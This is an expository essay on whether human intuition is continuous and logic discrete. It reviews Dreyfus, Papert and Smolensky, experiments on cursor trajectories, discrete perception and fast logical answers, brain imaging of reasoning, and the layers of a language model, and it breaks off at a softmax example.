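In *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus (1972) attacked the artificial intelligence of the time, in which programmers wrote rules of thumb for solving problems. He thought researchers' optimism rested on four assumptions: that the brain works with something like on/off switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that people can put all knowledge into such rules, and that the world consists of separate facts.

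Dreyfus challenged the assumption about switches by citing neuroscientists who had found graded voltages at synapses and no longer thought relays were adequate models of neurons. He also quoted von Neumann's view that trains of pulses carry meaning partly by their frequency. Dreyfus argued that all-or-none pulses would make the brain digital only if each pulse corresponded to a step in processing information, and that the brain is analog if the smallest meaningful unit is the rate of pulses. This test is sensible, but he overstated the result. He took von Neumann to be suggesting that the brain works exclusively like an analog computer, although the passage he quoted describes it as "part digital, part analog".

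Defenders of the digital view could reply that scientists can use step-by-step calculations to work out what the brain does. Dreyfus answered that this doesn't mean the brain itself works in steps. Planets, for example, don't solve equations as they orbit the sun. A solution of ions may reach equilibrium in moments, while a digital computer might need centuries to calculate the result.

Dreyfus accepted that scientists could in principle calculate the brain's physical processes in discrete steps, but he objected that such a simulation would not explain how a person thinks. This is a fair objection to a psychological theory, and it protects the claim that human intuition is continuous. It does not show that digital hardware rules out good judgement, because a machine can have good judgement without explaining how people think.

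Dreyfus's better-known argument is about skill. A good chess player focuses on the important part of the board instead of working through every line of play. People who recognise a family resemblance or understand an odd sentence do not seem to be following strict rules, either to themselves or to observers. They see the situation as a whole and notice what matters.

People might follow rules unconsciously, but Dreyfus thought this idea led to an endless regress. Suppose someone has to pick a red square out of an array of shapes. They might follow a rule to count the sides, but then they need a rule for recognising a side, and perhaps another for finding points along it. Context raises the same problem. A knife means different things at dinner, in an operating theatre and in a fight, so a program needs rules for recognising the context, and these rules depend on a wider context.

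A computer escapes the regress because its circuits carry out the simplest instructions without consulting further rules. Dreyfus anticipated this reply and argued that if behaviour can rest on processes that follow no instructions, skilled behaviour need not follow instructions at any level. He was right, but his argument shows only that skill could work without rules. It also has no bearing on whether the processing is continuous, since a network of McCulloch and Pitts's on/off units can recognise a pattern without looking up a rule.

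Dreyfus limited his claim to digital computers. He had no doubt that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one, with sense organs and a body, would be intelligent. In the book's preface, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger observed that, by Dreyfus's arguments, computers are handicapped more by lacking a body than by lacking a mind. Dreyfus held that people's bodies and needs determine what matters to them. He wrote that these needs are never fully determinate, so a machine that only passes through determinate states cannot simulate them.

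This is as close as Dreyfus came to the argument from continuity, but "determinate" does not mean "discrete". A voltage of exactly 3.1 volts is determinate, even though voltage can vary continuously. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his admission that the brain's physical processes are calculable in principle, since people's needs presumably depend on physical processes in their brains and bodies.

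Dreyfus criticized the attempt to program a fully formed adult intelligence and said less about machines that learn. He wrote that the question of whether a computer could start out like a child and work its way up to intelligence was beyond the psychology and computing of his day.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert (1968), who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, had already replied to Dreyfus's earlier papers with a memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. He accused Dreyfus of barely understanding the programs he criticised.

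Papert's most important point was about introspection. Dreyfus had asked, "How can a determinate process give rise to experienced indeterminacy?" Papert replied that one could just as well ask how small events in neurons give rise to the experience of largeness or blueness. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign that his retina was a mosaic of separate cells. An experience can therefore seem smooth even if the mechanism behind it has discrete parts. This weakens Dreyfus's evidence about skill, but introspection cannot show that people follow hidden rules either.

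Papert also argued against the idea that a machine with determinate symbols can deal only with determinate things. The letter x in an equation is a definite symbol, but the number it stands for may be unknown.

Papert also attributed to Dreyfus the argument that people can respond to an indefinite number of situations, while a computer has a finite number of states. Papert thought any precise version of this would be either false or trivial, and simple arithmetic supports him. Someone who met a new situation every second for a hundred years would meet about 3.2 billion of them, and just 32 on/off switches have more than 4 billion combinations. A machine therefore has enough states, though it also has to respond well.

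Finally, Papert accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as the failure of all. Dreyfus had worried about how long a computer takes to find an item in a long list, as if it had to check every item in turn. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can check the middle item, discard the half that cannot contain the target, and repeat, finding any of a million names in about 20 checks. Papert added that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and 1960s, without asking what one with a million times their capacity might do.

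Dreyfus and Papert were each partly right. Researchers eventually made much of their progress on tasks like recognising faces by training networks instead of writing rules, as Dreyfus's criticism of rules might suggest. But they did it on digital computers, with a different method and far more capacity, as Papert had thought possible.

### Smolensky's two processors

Smolensky, who invented the tensor-product method, made the connection between intuition and continuity much more precise. His *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) described two processors in the mind. Both are virtual machines, which means that another machine can run them, as a laptop runs a program.

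The conscious rule interpreter follows explicit instructions one at a time. People use it when they follow a recipe, apply a law or check a proof. Cultures put knowledge into this form because many people can share it, different people can check the results, and beginners can use it. Smolensky described the ordinary computer as a machine that follows the same kind of instructions, "but much faster and with perfect reliability". His description supplies a reason, otherwise missing from the argument from continuity, to expect computers to surpass people in logic. That reason applies only to carrying out and checking steps, not to deciding which steps to try. Smolensky imagined a system in which intuition proposes the steps of a proof and the rule interpreter checks them.

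The intuitive processor handles nearly everything else that people do skilfully, including perception, practised movement, fluent speech and expert judgement. Many cognitive scientists assumed that it also follows rules, only unconsciously. Smolensky rejected this because programs built on that assumption were too brittle, experts could not put much of their knowledge into rules, and the assumption had revealed almost nothing about the brain. He proposed instead that the intuitive processor is a continuous dynamical system. Its state is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit in a network, and a typical equation for how they change is

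aᵢ′ = −aᵢ + f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ),

where aᵢ is the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and f is a smooth, S-shaped function. The system's knowledge is in the connection strengths, which change with experience.

An everyday concept such as "coffee" is a pattern across many units rather than a single unit, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky illustrated this with an example adapted from Pylyshyn. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that includes features such as "burnt odour" and "brown liquid touching porcelain". This pattern represents coffee as it appears in a cup, and starting from a can of coffee would leave a different one. Because the pattern for coffee depends on context, no law stated in terms of coffee and cups can be exact. Smolensky held that the exact laws apply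 only to units and connections, and that descriptions in everyday concepts are incomplete, informal or approximate.

His example of expert intuition was a network that answered questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when one resistance increases. The network moved towards the state that best satisfied many soft constraints, each of which others could override. It had no list of physical laws to apply in order.

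In a simplified case, a battery drives current through two resistors in series, and someone increases the resistance of one. The current falls, so the voltage across the other resistor falls too. Suppose one constraint, with strength 3, is that current falls when resistance rises, and another, with strength 2, is that the current and the other resistor's voltage rise or fall together. An answer's score is the total strength of the constraints it satisfies minus the total strength of those it violates.

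| Current | Voltage across the other resistor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Falls | Rises | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Rises | Rises | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Rises | Falls | −3 − 2 = −5 |

The best answer is the correct one, and an observer might think the network had applied Ohm's law. Now suppose someone wrongly tells the network that the voltage rose. A system of strict logical rules would face a contradiction, from which it could derive anything. The network still has a best remaining answer, with a score of 1, in which the current falls. Smolensky's actual network similarly gave sensible answers when it had bad information or too little time, and it always gave the correct answer when it had a well-posed question and unlimited time. He compared this with physics, where Newton's laws are an excellent approximation under the right conditions, although quantum mechanics is the deeper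 theory.

In this simplified case, each quantity can only rise or fall, so the network can tolerate contradictions without continuous states. Smolensky's circuit model was one of a family of models whose units were also either on or off and changed in discrete time steps. He regarded such models as discrete approximations of continuous ones, partly because researchers could train networks with several layers only after they replaced sharp thresholds with smooth curves. That is a good reason to describe networks with continuous mathematics, but the success of the on/off version suggests that its flexibility came from weighing many constraints together rather than from strict continuity.

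Smolensky wrote that "discrete and continuous machines can of course simulate each other", and he thought the choice between them was not the real issue for cognitive science. When a digital computer simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activities and connection strengths, not for concepts such as coffee or cups, so the simulation does not contradict his claim about exact laws. Smolensky's theory, if true, would support the claim that human intuition is continuous, but gives no reason to think digital hardware cannot support intuition.

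He also did not think that logic requires separate, discrete machinery in the brain. A network that understands language could store a rule as a pattern of activity. When a situation matches the rule's condition, the part of the pattern that represents the condition brings back the rest, and the network's language ability turns the words into action. With practice, the connections learn to produce the action directly from the situation, before the network can retrieve the rule. This would explain why beginners can often report their steps while experts cannot. It also means that someone doing logic is running a slow, approximately discrete process on the same continuous system that produces intuition.

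In the same journal issue, Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields questioned Smolensky's emphasis on one level. They pointed out that anyone who knows the exact equations for the units, and which patterns correspond to which concepts, can calculate how the concepts will change as precisely as they like. They also asked why the exact laws should hold for units, since descriptions of units might only approximate neurons, and descriptions of neurons might only approximate chemistry. Smolensky could reply that the calculation still relies on the equations for the units, so it does not provide exact laws about concepts. But he did not prove that the exact laws hold at the level of units rather than a lower one.

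In their own commentary, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, called connectionism the most serious challenge yet to the view that thinking consists of manipulating representations. At first they feared that Smolensky had merely replaced ordinary symbols with smaller ones, but on a second reading they decided he had not, because what a unit stands for can depend on context. Researchers almost always ran such networks on digital computers, which suggests that Hubert Dreyfus's deeper objection was to rules, not digital hardware.

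### Randomness and learning

George Dyson, a historian of science and Freeman Dyson's son, puts more weight on unpredictability. In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* (2015), he argues that no single deterministic machine will ever think as people do, and that creativity and intuition need a nondeterministic machine that can learn, make mistakes and abandon logic at any moment. He expects machines that think for themselves to be analog, meaning that their behaviour depends on the connections in a network and the frequency of pulses, not on the state of each component. He allows that such a machine could run on digital parts.

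None of these abilities requires continuity. Watt's governor is continuous, but its equations are deterministic. A digital computer can make random choices, as Turing's did when it imitated a differential analyser, and digital programs can learn. George Dyson allows that analog processes can run on digital components, so his view doesn't count against digital hardware.

A more recent idea pairs logic with programs that people write by hand and intuition with machine learning. A programmer might write a rule that makes a computer recognise a handwritten 7 by its horizontal and slanting strokes. The rule fails when somebody curves the top or adds a bar through the middle. A network trained on thousands of examples can handle such variations, but nobody may be able to explain in simple terms how it does so. Similarly, people can recognise an old friend without being able to explain how.

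This comparison explains, without mentioning continuity, why intuitive judgements are hard to put into words. The trained network runs on digital hardware, and each of its steps is an explicit multiplication or addition, but we lack an account of these steps in everyday concepts. Smolensky thought intuition lacked the same kind of account. The pairing is only rough, because a trained network can learn to follow logical rules, and a handwritten program can be so long that no one understands its behaviour.

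### A translation between two formats

Yang's 2026 proposal about conscious access divides the mind by format, into a continuous system and a symbolic one. The continuous system runs many processes at once, while the symbolic system handles one operation at a time. This is why people can walk and listen to music together but cannot consciously solve two sums at once. Yang argues against dividing the mind by speed, as psychologists often do when they contrast fast, intuitive thinking with slow, deliberate thinking. A well-practised logical inference can be quick, while a perceptual judgement from noisy evidence can take seconds.

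Yang accepts that spikes are all-or-none but treats this as a detail of how neurons carry graded information. For Yang, a symbol is a category that stays the same when the size or type of input changes. The evidence includes human neurons that respond to a particular person's photograph, written name and spoken name, but not to other people's. Yang links consciousness to the translation into symbols, which also works in reverse, from symbols back to perception and action.

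The formats might produce different errors in arithmetic. Someone who estimates 3.2 + 4.9 by a feeling for size gives answers scattered around 8.1, and the scatter grows with the numbers. Someone who calculates might instead answer 7.1 after forgetting to carry, or 81 after dropping the decimal point, and the same kinds of mistake appear with much larger numbers. Misreading 3.2 as 0.2 would lead to 5.1, although Yang writes that no one would ever give that answer. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of the format behind it, and researchers would need to compare the pattern of many errors.

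Smolensky had raised several problems for the idea of a mind with two separate formats: how the two parts would communicate, how a skill would pass from one to the other with practice, and why people make mistakes in logic. Yang's translation addresses the first problem most directly. The two accounts also differ about why deliberate thinking is serial. In Yang's account, the brain can perform only one operation on symbols at a time because symbols from all the senses pass through a common pathway. Smolensky attributed the limit to people's ability to follow only one verbal instruction at a time. He suggested that pianists, who learn to read several notes together, might consciously apply several musical rules at once. An experiment with pianists might help decide between the two accounts.

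If Yang is right, one of the brain's two main systems is discrete, so the brain is not entirely continuous. Yang also offers the account as a plan for artificial intelligence that combines neural networks with symbols, so continuity is not a barrier for machines in this account.

### Competence and consciousness

Papert noticed that people discussing what machines could do often slipped into discussing whether machines would have experiences like ours. The same thing happens in discussions of intuition. Someone may accept that a digital machine could recognise faces or judge chess positions as well as any person, yet deny that it would be conscious of anything.

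Some people hold that consciousness requires analog processing. Campero and colleagues put this among the objections that, if correct, would make digital consciousness impossible, not just difficult. They ask whether analog processing is essential or just the brain's way of carrying out a function that a digital machine could also carry out. Those who think it is essential can cite a proof by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that some differential equations have solutions no digital computer can calculate. But nobody has shown that brains use such solutions, or that consciousness would depend on them if they did. Even if consciousness requires analog processing, engineers might still build conscious machines with analog hardware modelled on the brain.

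"Intuition" sometimes means a feeling as well as a skill. Doctors may say that a diagnosis "feels right" before they can explain why. If intuition includes that feeling, a machine must be conscious to have intuition, and testing its diagnoses could not settle whether it has the feeling. But the prediction that machines will surpass people in logic and not in intuition is about performance, so the relevant question is how often the diagnosis is correct.

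## Experiments on intuition and logic in people

If Smolensky was right that people have an intuitive processor and a separate rule interpreter, quick, effortless judgements should change smoothly as they form, while deliberate reasoning should move from one distinct state to the next. Psychologists cannot observe either process directly, so they measure how long people take to answer, how their hands move toward an answer, and which parts of the brain receive more blood.

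### A hand drawn towards the wrong picture

Recognising a spoken word is a simple case of intuition, because it takes a fraction of a second and nobody can report the steps. The sounds of a word arrive one after another, so someone who has heard only "can" may be about to hear "candy" or "candle". If the brain works in discrete stages, it identifies the word before sending anything to the systems that control movement. If it works continuously, both words become partly active and influence the hand's movement before the brain has identified which one it is hearing.

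Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich (2005), in *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors*, tested this with 42 students, who used a computer mouse to click on whichever of two pictures a recorded voice named. The pictures were in the top corners of the screen, and the cursor started at the bottom centre. The word came half a second after the pictures appeared. By then most students had begun to move the cursor upwards, so hearing the word could change the cursor's direction. The two names sounded alike in some trials (candle and candy) but not in others (candle and jacket).

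The students clicked on the wrong picture in 8.9 per cent of trials when the names were similar and in 2.5 per cent when they were not. Spivey and colleagues analysed only the paths that ended on the correct picture. When the names were similar, the average path was longer (30.4 centimetres instead of 26.7) and stayed midway between the pictures for longer. The cursor was reliably nearer to the correct picture from 43 per cent of the way through the movement when the names differed, but only from 76 per cent when they were similar. Spivey and colleagues concluded that the two words acted like attractors of nearly equal strength, pulling the hand towards their midpoint until one dominated.

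An average path can mislead, as the dispute over ramping and jumping neurons showed. Suppose the hand goes directly to the candy on 80 per cent of trials, and on the other 20 per cent goes to the candle and then turns back. Halfway through, the cursor is 5 centimetres to the right of centre on the direct trials and 10 centimetres to the left on the others. The average is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 centimetres to the right, which looks like a mild pull towards the candle, although the cursor was not at that point halfway through any trial.

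To check for such a mixture, Spivey and colleagues measured how far each path bent towards the wrong picture and calculated a bimodality coefficient, which for large samples is roughly

b = (s² + 1) / (k + 3),

where s measures how lopsided the distribution is and k how heavy its tails are compared with a bell curve. A bell curve gives b = 0.33, a flat distribution gives 0.56, and two sharp spikes give 1. Researchers usually take a value above about 0.555 as a sign of two groups. The value was 0.38 for similar names and 0.37 for different ones, and the two distributions had almost exactly the same shape.

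This is good evidence against a simple mixture of direct paths and corrected mistakes, but weaker evidence against mixtures of three or more types. If 20 per cent of paths had a bend of 1, 60 per cent a bend of 2 and 20 per cent a bend of 3, with nothing in between, b would be only 0.4.

### Smooth paths from discrete decisions

A discrete process can also produce smooth paths on every trial. *Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks* (Van der Wel, Eder and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the curves with a model that identifies the word all at once. In the model, the hand first moves straight up. Once the word is identified, a second movement towards the correct picture starts before the first has ended, and the two add up to a curve instead of a corner. If "candy" takes longer to identify when there is a candle on the screen, the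 sideways movement starts later and the path stays near the middle for longer, even though the candle never attracts the hand. *Pushing forward in embodied cognition* (2014) similarly argues that a path that never crosses to the wrong side may bend only because the person decided later.

Spivey, Dale and colleagues (2010) answered in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?* with an experiment that Kukona, Rueckl and colleagues had presented in 2008. It used three pictures. The correct one, such as a goat, was at the top centre, with a ghost on one side and a pickle on the other. Both movements in van der Wel's model would go straight up, so the path should be straight, but on average it bent towards the ghost. Spivey and colleagues proposed that the brain prepares a movement towards each picture and blends these movements, weighting each by how active the picture's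 word is. For example, if there are two pictures, 10 centimetres to the left and right of centre, equal weights of 0.5 aim the hand at the middle. Weights of 0.7 for the right-hand picture and 0.3 for the left aim it 4 centimetres to the right of centre, and weights of 1 and 0 aim it at the right-hand picture.

The bend towards the ghost is hard to explain unless the wrong word sometimes reaches the systems that control movement. But the bend is again an average, and a few trials with a large detour could produce it. Spivey and colleagues also accepted that some movements come from a sequence of discrete commands. In one experiment, people had to click on a green square, and the green sometimes moved to another square after the hand had started moving. About 90 per cent of the paths on those trials had a sharp angle.

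Later researchers found sharp angles even when nothing on the screen changed. In *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 60 people who classified animals, for example by deciding whether a whale is a fish or a mammal. Unlike the whale, typical animals resemble most others in their class. The researchers sorted the movement paths by shape.

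| Shape of path | Typical animals | Atypical animals |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the answer | 68% | 52% |
| Slightly curved | 16% | 12% |
| Large smooth detour | 7% | 12% |
| To the wrong answer, then a sharp turn | 7% | 18% |
| Two sharp turns | 2% | 8% |

The average path bends more for atypical animals, but the table suggests that this is mostly because people changed their minds more often, not because every path bent a little further. *Lost to translation* treats a sharp turn as a sign of two separate, successive responses. Wulff and colleagues are more cautious, because a preference may build up gradually while the hand moves only in occasional bursts, so that a smooth decision produces an angular path. In Van der Wel's model, by contrast, a sudden decision produces a smooth path.

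Cursor paths can therefore show roughly when someone starts to favour an answer and whether they also considered another, but they don't reveal the format of the underlying process. *Continuous Dynamics in Real-Time Cognition* draws a much broader conclusion from such experiments, that thinking as it happens is best described as a continuously changing pattern of neural activity instead of logical operations on discrete symbols. Most of the evidence comes from tasks like recognising a word or a picture, so people could still use symbols when they check a proof, even if all of that evidence is right.

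### Does perception come in moments?

Some researchers think perception is discrete in time. On this view, people see a series of separate moments, like the frames of a film, and only seem to see a continuous stream.

Wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards. If a wheel has spokes 30 degrees apart and turns 27 degrees between frames, each frame looks the same as if the wheel had turned 3 degrees backwards. People occasionally see real wheels turn backwards in steady light too, which is some evidence that the brain also takes frames. But the illusion in steady light may have another cause, such as competition in the brain between two interpretations of the movement. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* quotes a 2003 review of this and other evidence, in which the neuroscientists Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch concluded only that nobody had settled the question "one way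 or another".

Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski argued more firmly for discrete perception in *Time Slices* (2016). In their most striking example, a red disk flashes, followed quickly by a green one in a different place. People see a single disk that moves across and changes colour halfway. They cannot have seen it turn green before the green disk appeared, so the brain must have put the experience together afterwards.

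The brain can take surprisingly long to settle on what a person sees. When two pairs of lines appear one after the other in the same place, with the lines in each pair slightly offset, people see a single pair whose offset is a blend of the two. Showing both pairs took only 60 milliseconds, but magnetic pulses to the back of the head could still change which offset dominated up to 400 milliseconds later.

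A simple series of snapshots does not fit the evidence either. People can detect motion from differences of only 3 milliseconds, which a camera taking a picture every 40 milliseconds would miss. Herzog and colleagues therefore proposed that the brain first analyses the scene unconsciously and almost continuously, and that the person becomes conscious of the result all at once when this analysis settles into an attractor. They compared this to a digital watch, which counts the fast vibrations of a crystal but changes its display only once a minute, though conscious moments need not be equally long.

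Tomer Fekete and colleagues objected that a sliding window would explain the same illusions. If experience at each moment reflects the previous few hundred milliseconds, it can be delayed and still be continuous. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog replied in *Building perception block by block* (2019) that such a window makes the wrong prediction for the two-disk illusion. The window would contain only the first disk, then both, then only the second, so people should see a still disk, then movement, then another still disk. But they see only the movement. This counts against a window that immediately makes everything in it conscious, but a more selective continuous process might leave out the still disks.

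A stronger test uses a display of lines that seem to stream outwards from the centre. *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (2026) explains that if one line has a small offset, people see the same offset in all the others, and if two lines have opposite offsets, people cannot report them separately. *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (2019) reports that offsets combine within a window of up to 450 milliseconds that opens when the display starts. Offsets in different windows do not combine, even if they are close together in space and time. For someone with a 450-millisecond window, offsets at 50 and 400 milliseconds would merge, while offsets at 400 and 500 would stay separate. If the window slid continuously, the closer pair should merge at least as easily. It is not yet clear when such windows open in everyday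 life, where scenes have no clear beginning.

Other researchers have looked for the frames in brain rhythms. Neurons at the back of the head are active together in waves that repeat 7 to 14 times a second. According to *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* (2026), two studies in 2009 found that people's chance of seeing a faint flash depended on the phase of this wave just before the flash. That could mean perception comes in frames of about 100 milliseconds. But Tseng, Chen and Hsu (2023), in *The Effect of the Peristimulus α Phase on Visual Perception*, note that some later studies support the effect and others contradict it. Even if the effect is real, sensitivity might rise and fall smoothly with the wave, without frames.

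The lengths also differ across experiments, at 40, 100 or 450 milliseconds. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has found a single sampling rate that holds across tasks, though their theory does not require one. Critics doubt that the question is defined well enough to test. *Consciousness Without Content* reports their argument that the supposed evidence for discrete perception also fits continuous theories, and that researchers sometimes confuse how long a stimulus must last with how long the experience of it lasts. The psychologist Peter White has written that it is unclear what evidence would show that frames exist.

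If Herzog and colleagues are right, perception is discrete in time but not necessarily in any other way. A conscious moment might contain a colour or a duration of any value, just as a frame of photographic film can have any shade of grey. Their theory also places a nearly continuous process beneath these moments. The brain would therefore not be digital, even though seeing, which Smolensky assigned to the intuitive processor, would end in separate states.

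### The bat and the ball

Psychologists who study reasoning usually divide it by speed and effort. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1, so

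b + (b + 1) = 1.10,

which gives 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

In the two-system account, the fast, automatic System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents, and the slow, effortful System 2 may then check and correct it. Yang traces the idea to work by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans in 1974. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the names in 2000, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* in 2011.

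The theory's two systems differ in speed, effort and whether people are aware of the steps. None of these determines whether a system is continuous or discrete. The argument from continuity would have a basis in psychology if the theory said that System 1 was continuous and System 2 discrete, but it does not. It is also unclear whether there are two systems. Yang cites David Melnikoff and John Bargh, who argued in 2018 that the supposed features of each system do not occur together as the theory requires. For example, a process can be fast but deliberate, or automatic but within a person's control.

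### Logical answers within three seconds

If logic belongs to a slow system, people who have no time to think should not be able to use it. The psychologists Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this by asking people to answer each problem twice. *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic* (Jarrett, 2016) describes their four experiments, which had hundreds of participants. In one experiment, people had three seconds to give their first answer. In another, they also had to remember a pattern of dots on a grid, which was meant to occupy the mental capacity they would otherwise use to reason deliberately. After their first answer, they could think for as long as they liked and change it.

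One problem describes a group of 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers. Person L, a member of the group, is strong. Is L more likely to be a technician or a boxer? The stereotype suggests a boxer. But if all 5 boxers and one in twenty technicians are strong, the group contains 5 strong boxers and about 50 strong technicians, so L is about ten times as likely to be a technician. A boxer would be the better answer only if strength were more than 199 times as common among boxers as among technicians.

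Jarrett gives approximate proportions for three of the four possible patterns, and the fourth is what remains.

| First answer | Final answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | About 50% |
| Wrong | Right | About 10% |
| Right | Right | About 30% |
| Right | Wrong | About 10% |

Deliberation corrected a wrong answer in only about one case in ten. About three quarters of the correct final answers (30 out of 40) had been right from the start.

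These problems have only two possible answers, so some of the correct first answers were probably lucky guesses. Guessing cannot explain all of them, because people answered differently when the stereotype and the numbers favored the same answer. Three seconds and a memory task also may not rule out deliberation completely, since someone who knows about base rates may need only a moment to notice the number 995.

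Bago and De Neys later used the same method with the bat-and-ball problem itself, in seven studies published in 2019. Many people who solved the problem after thinking it over had already solved it under time pressure and with a memory load. That makes chance an unlikely explanation for the original result, but the same researchers ran both sets of studies, and any flaw in their method would affect both.

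To explain the results, Bago and De Neys proposed that a problem can trigger several competing intuitions at once, some based on stereotypes and some on logic. If one is much stronger, people give that answer and keep it. If two are similar in strength, people feel less sure and are more likely to think again. In line with this, participants who were less confident in their first answer spent longer on the second and changed it more often.

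This looks like the competition between "candle" and "candy", with graded strengths and one winner. But a count of discrete votes could produce the same behaviour. An answer favoured by 90 of 100 units wins easily, but a small change can reverse the result if only 52 favour it.

Response times are also a poor guide to whether the underlying process is discrete or continuous. A digital computer can carry out billions of discrete steps in three seconds, and a continuous system may take minutes to settle. People who give a fast logical answer did not have time to work through the steps consciously, one after another, but the answer could come from a continuous process or from a rule that practice has made automatic.

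The experiments undermine the pairing of intuition with error and of logic with slow, explicit steps. If logical answers can be intuitive, then anyone who claims that machines will surpass people in logic but not in intuition has to specify whether an immediate logical answer counts as logic or intuition. Under the definitions used here, it counts as intuition because the person cannot report the steps.

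### Logic without the language areas

When people reason in explicit steps, they often seem to talk themselves through the problem, so logic might simply be a use of language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested this idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology using functional magnetic resonance imaging. This brain imaging method detects changes in blood oxygen, which rises where neurons have been more active.

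The areas that process language differ slightly in position from one person to the next. The researchers therefore located them in each of 29 adults by comparing brain activity while the person read sentences and while they read lists of made-up words. Between 17 and 23 of the adults then did each of three kinds of task:

- Finding a rule: participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. The comparison was with applying a rule they already knew.
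- Judging syllogisms: an easy one stated that a block is not yellow if it is large, added that it is large, and concluded that it is not yellow. A hard one had the same first premise, added that the block is yellow, and concluded that it is not large.
- Finding the odd one out among four patterns: the hard patterns required reasoning, while people could solve the easy ones at a glance.

If people reason in language, the language areas should work harder when the logic is harder. They hardly did.

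| Comparison | Extra response in the language areas (% change in signal) |
|---|---|
| Sentences minus made-up words | 1.55 |
| Finding a rule minus applying it | 0.26 |
| Hard minus easy syllogisms | −0.04 |
| Hard minus easy patterns | 0.15 |

The results for syllogisms and patterns are too small to distinguish from zero. The language areas responded strongly to both kinds of syllogism, about as much as to ordinary sentences, presumably because people had to read them. Subtracting one condition from the other cancels out whatever the two share, so it would not reveal a contribution that the language areas made equally to easy and hard inferences.

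The researchers therefore also tested two men whom extensive damage to the left side of the brain had left with severe aphasia, a loss of language. Neither could reliably tell who had splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, and they did no worse than people of their age without brain damage. They also scored well above the average for their age on a standard pattern-completion test.

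The study had only two patients, but neither should have been able to do this if people needed intact language to reason. The evidence is weaker for pure deduction, because the patients could not be tested on syllogisms, which consist of sentences. The pattern test requires people to guess a rule as well as draw conclusions from it. The study also does not show whether children need language to learn to reason.

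These experiments show that people can reason logically without the brain areas that handle spoken and written language. At least for adult logic, this is hard to reconcile with Piccinini's view that people have a language of thought closely tied to the languages they speak. It fits Fodor's mentalese better, since mentalese was never supposed to be English. The paper's full title refers to a language of thought, but the experiments do not show that one exists, and Kean and colleagues list several formats that people might use instead.

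People might reason by mental logic, applying rules to abstract symbols. From "if a block is large, then it is not yellow" and "this block is yellow", a rule yields "this block is not large", whatever the words mean. They might instead use mental models, building something like a scale model of the situation. For example, they might picture the blocks that the first premise allows, discard those that aren't yellow, and see that no large ones are left. A third possibility is a probabilistic language of thought, in which people run something like small computer programs whose concepts carry graded probabilities. Mental logic is discrete, a mental model might be analog, and a probabilistic language of thought combines discrete structure with continuous quantities.

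Finding rules and solving patterns engaged a network of frontal and parietal areas that is active in many demanding tasks, including remembering positions on a grid. The location of this activity does not settle whether people reason with mental models, which depend on spatial imagery and working memory, because the same network also responds to arithmetic and to reading computer code. Hard syllogisms engaged other frontal and parietal areas more than easy ones did, but not this network, so the brain does not seem to have a single logic system that could be discrete as a whole.

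Blood flow is a poor measure of whether neurons use a discrete or a graded code. Each small volume in a scan contains many thousands of neurons, and the response takes several seconds to build up. Suppose, for simplicity, that a volume contains 1,000 neurons. If half of them fire 40 times a second and the rest are silent, as they might in an on-off code, they produce 20,000 spikes a second. If all of them fire at a moderate 20 times a second, as they might in a graded code, they also produce 20,000, and the scanner would record much the same signal.

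## What is found inside artificial neural networks

Unlike neuroscientists with a brain scanner, researchers who study an artificial network can read every number in it, change any of them, and rerun it from the same starting point. They can therefore find out what kind of process leads to a logical answer, at least in a machine.

### Three layers of a language model

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Whether the model is discrete or continuous depends on which layer one describes.

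At the lowest level, the hardware is binary. A chip might store each number in the model as 16 bits, which allow only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different patterns.

In the middle layer, these patterns represent finely graded numbers. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019). It then repeatedly multiplies and adds these numbers and applies smooth functions to them. A slight change to one number in a list usually changes the result only slightly.

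The top layer is discrete again, because the model has to produce a token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, give the standard formula:

probabilities = softmax(Wh),

where h is the final list of numbers and the weights W turn it into one score for each token. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here is an example with only three tokens.

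| | candle | candy | jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability if the score for "candle" rises to 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

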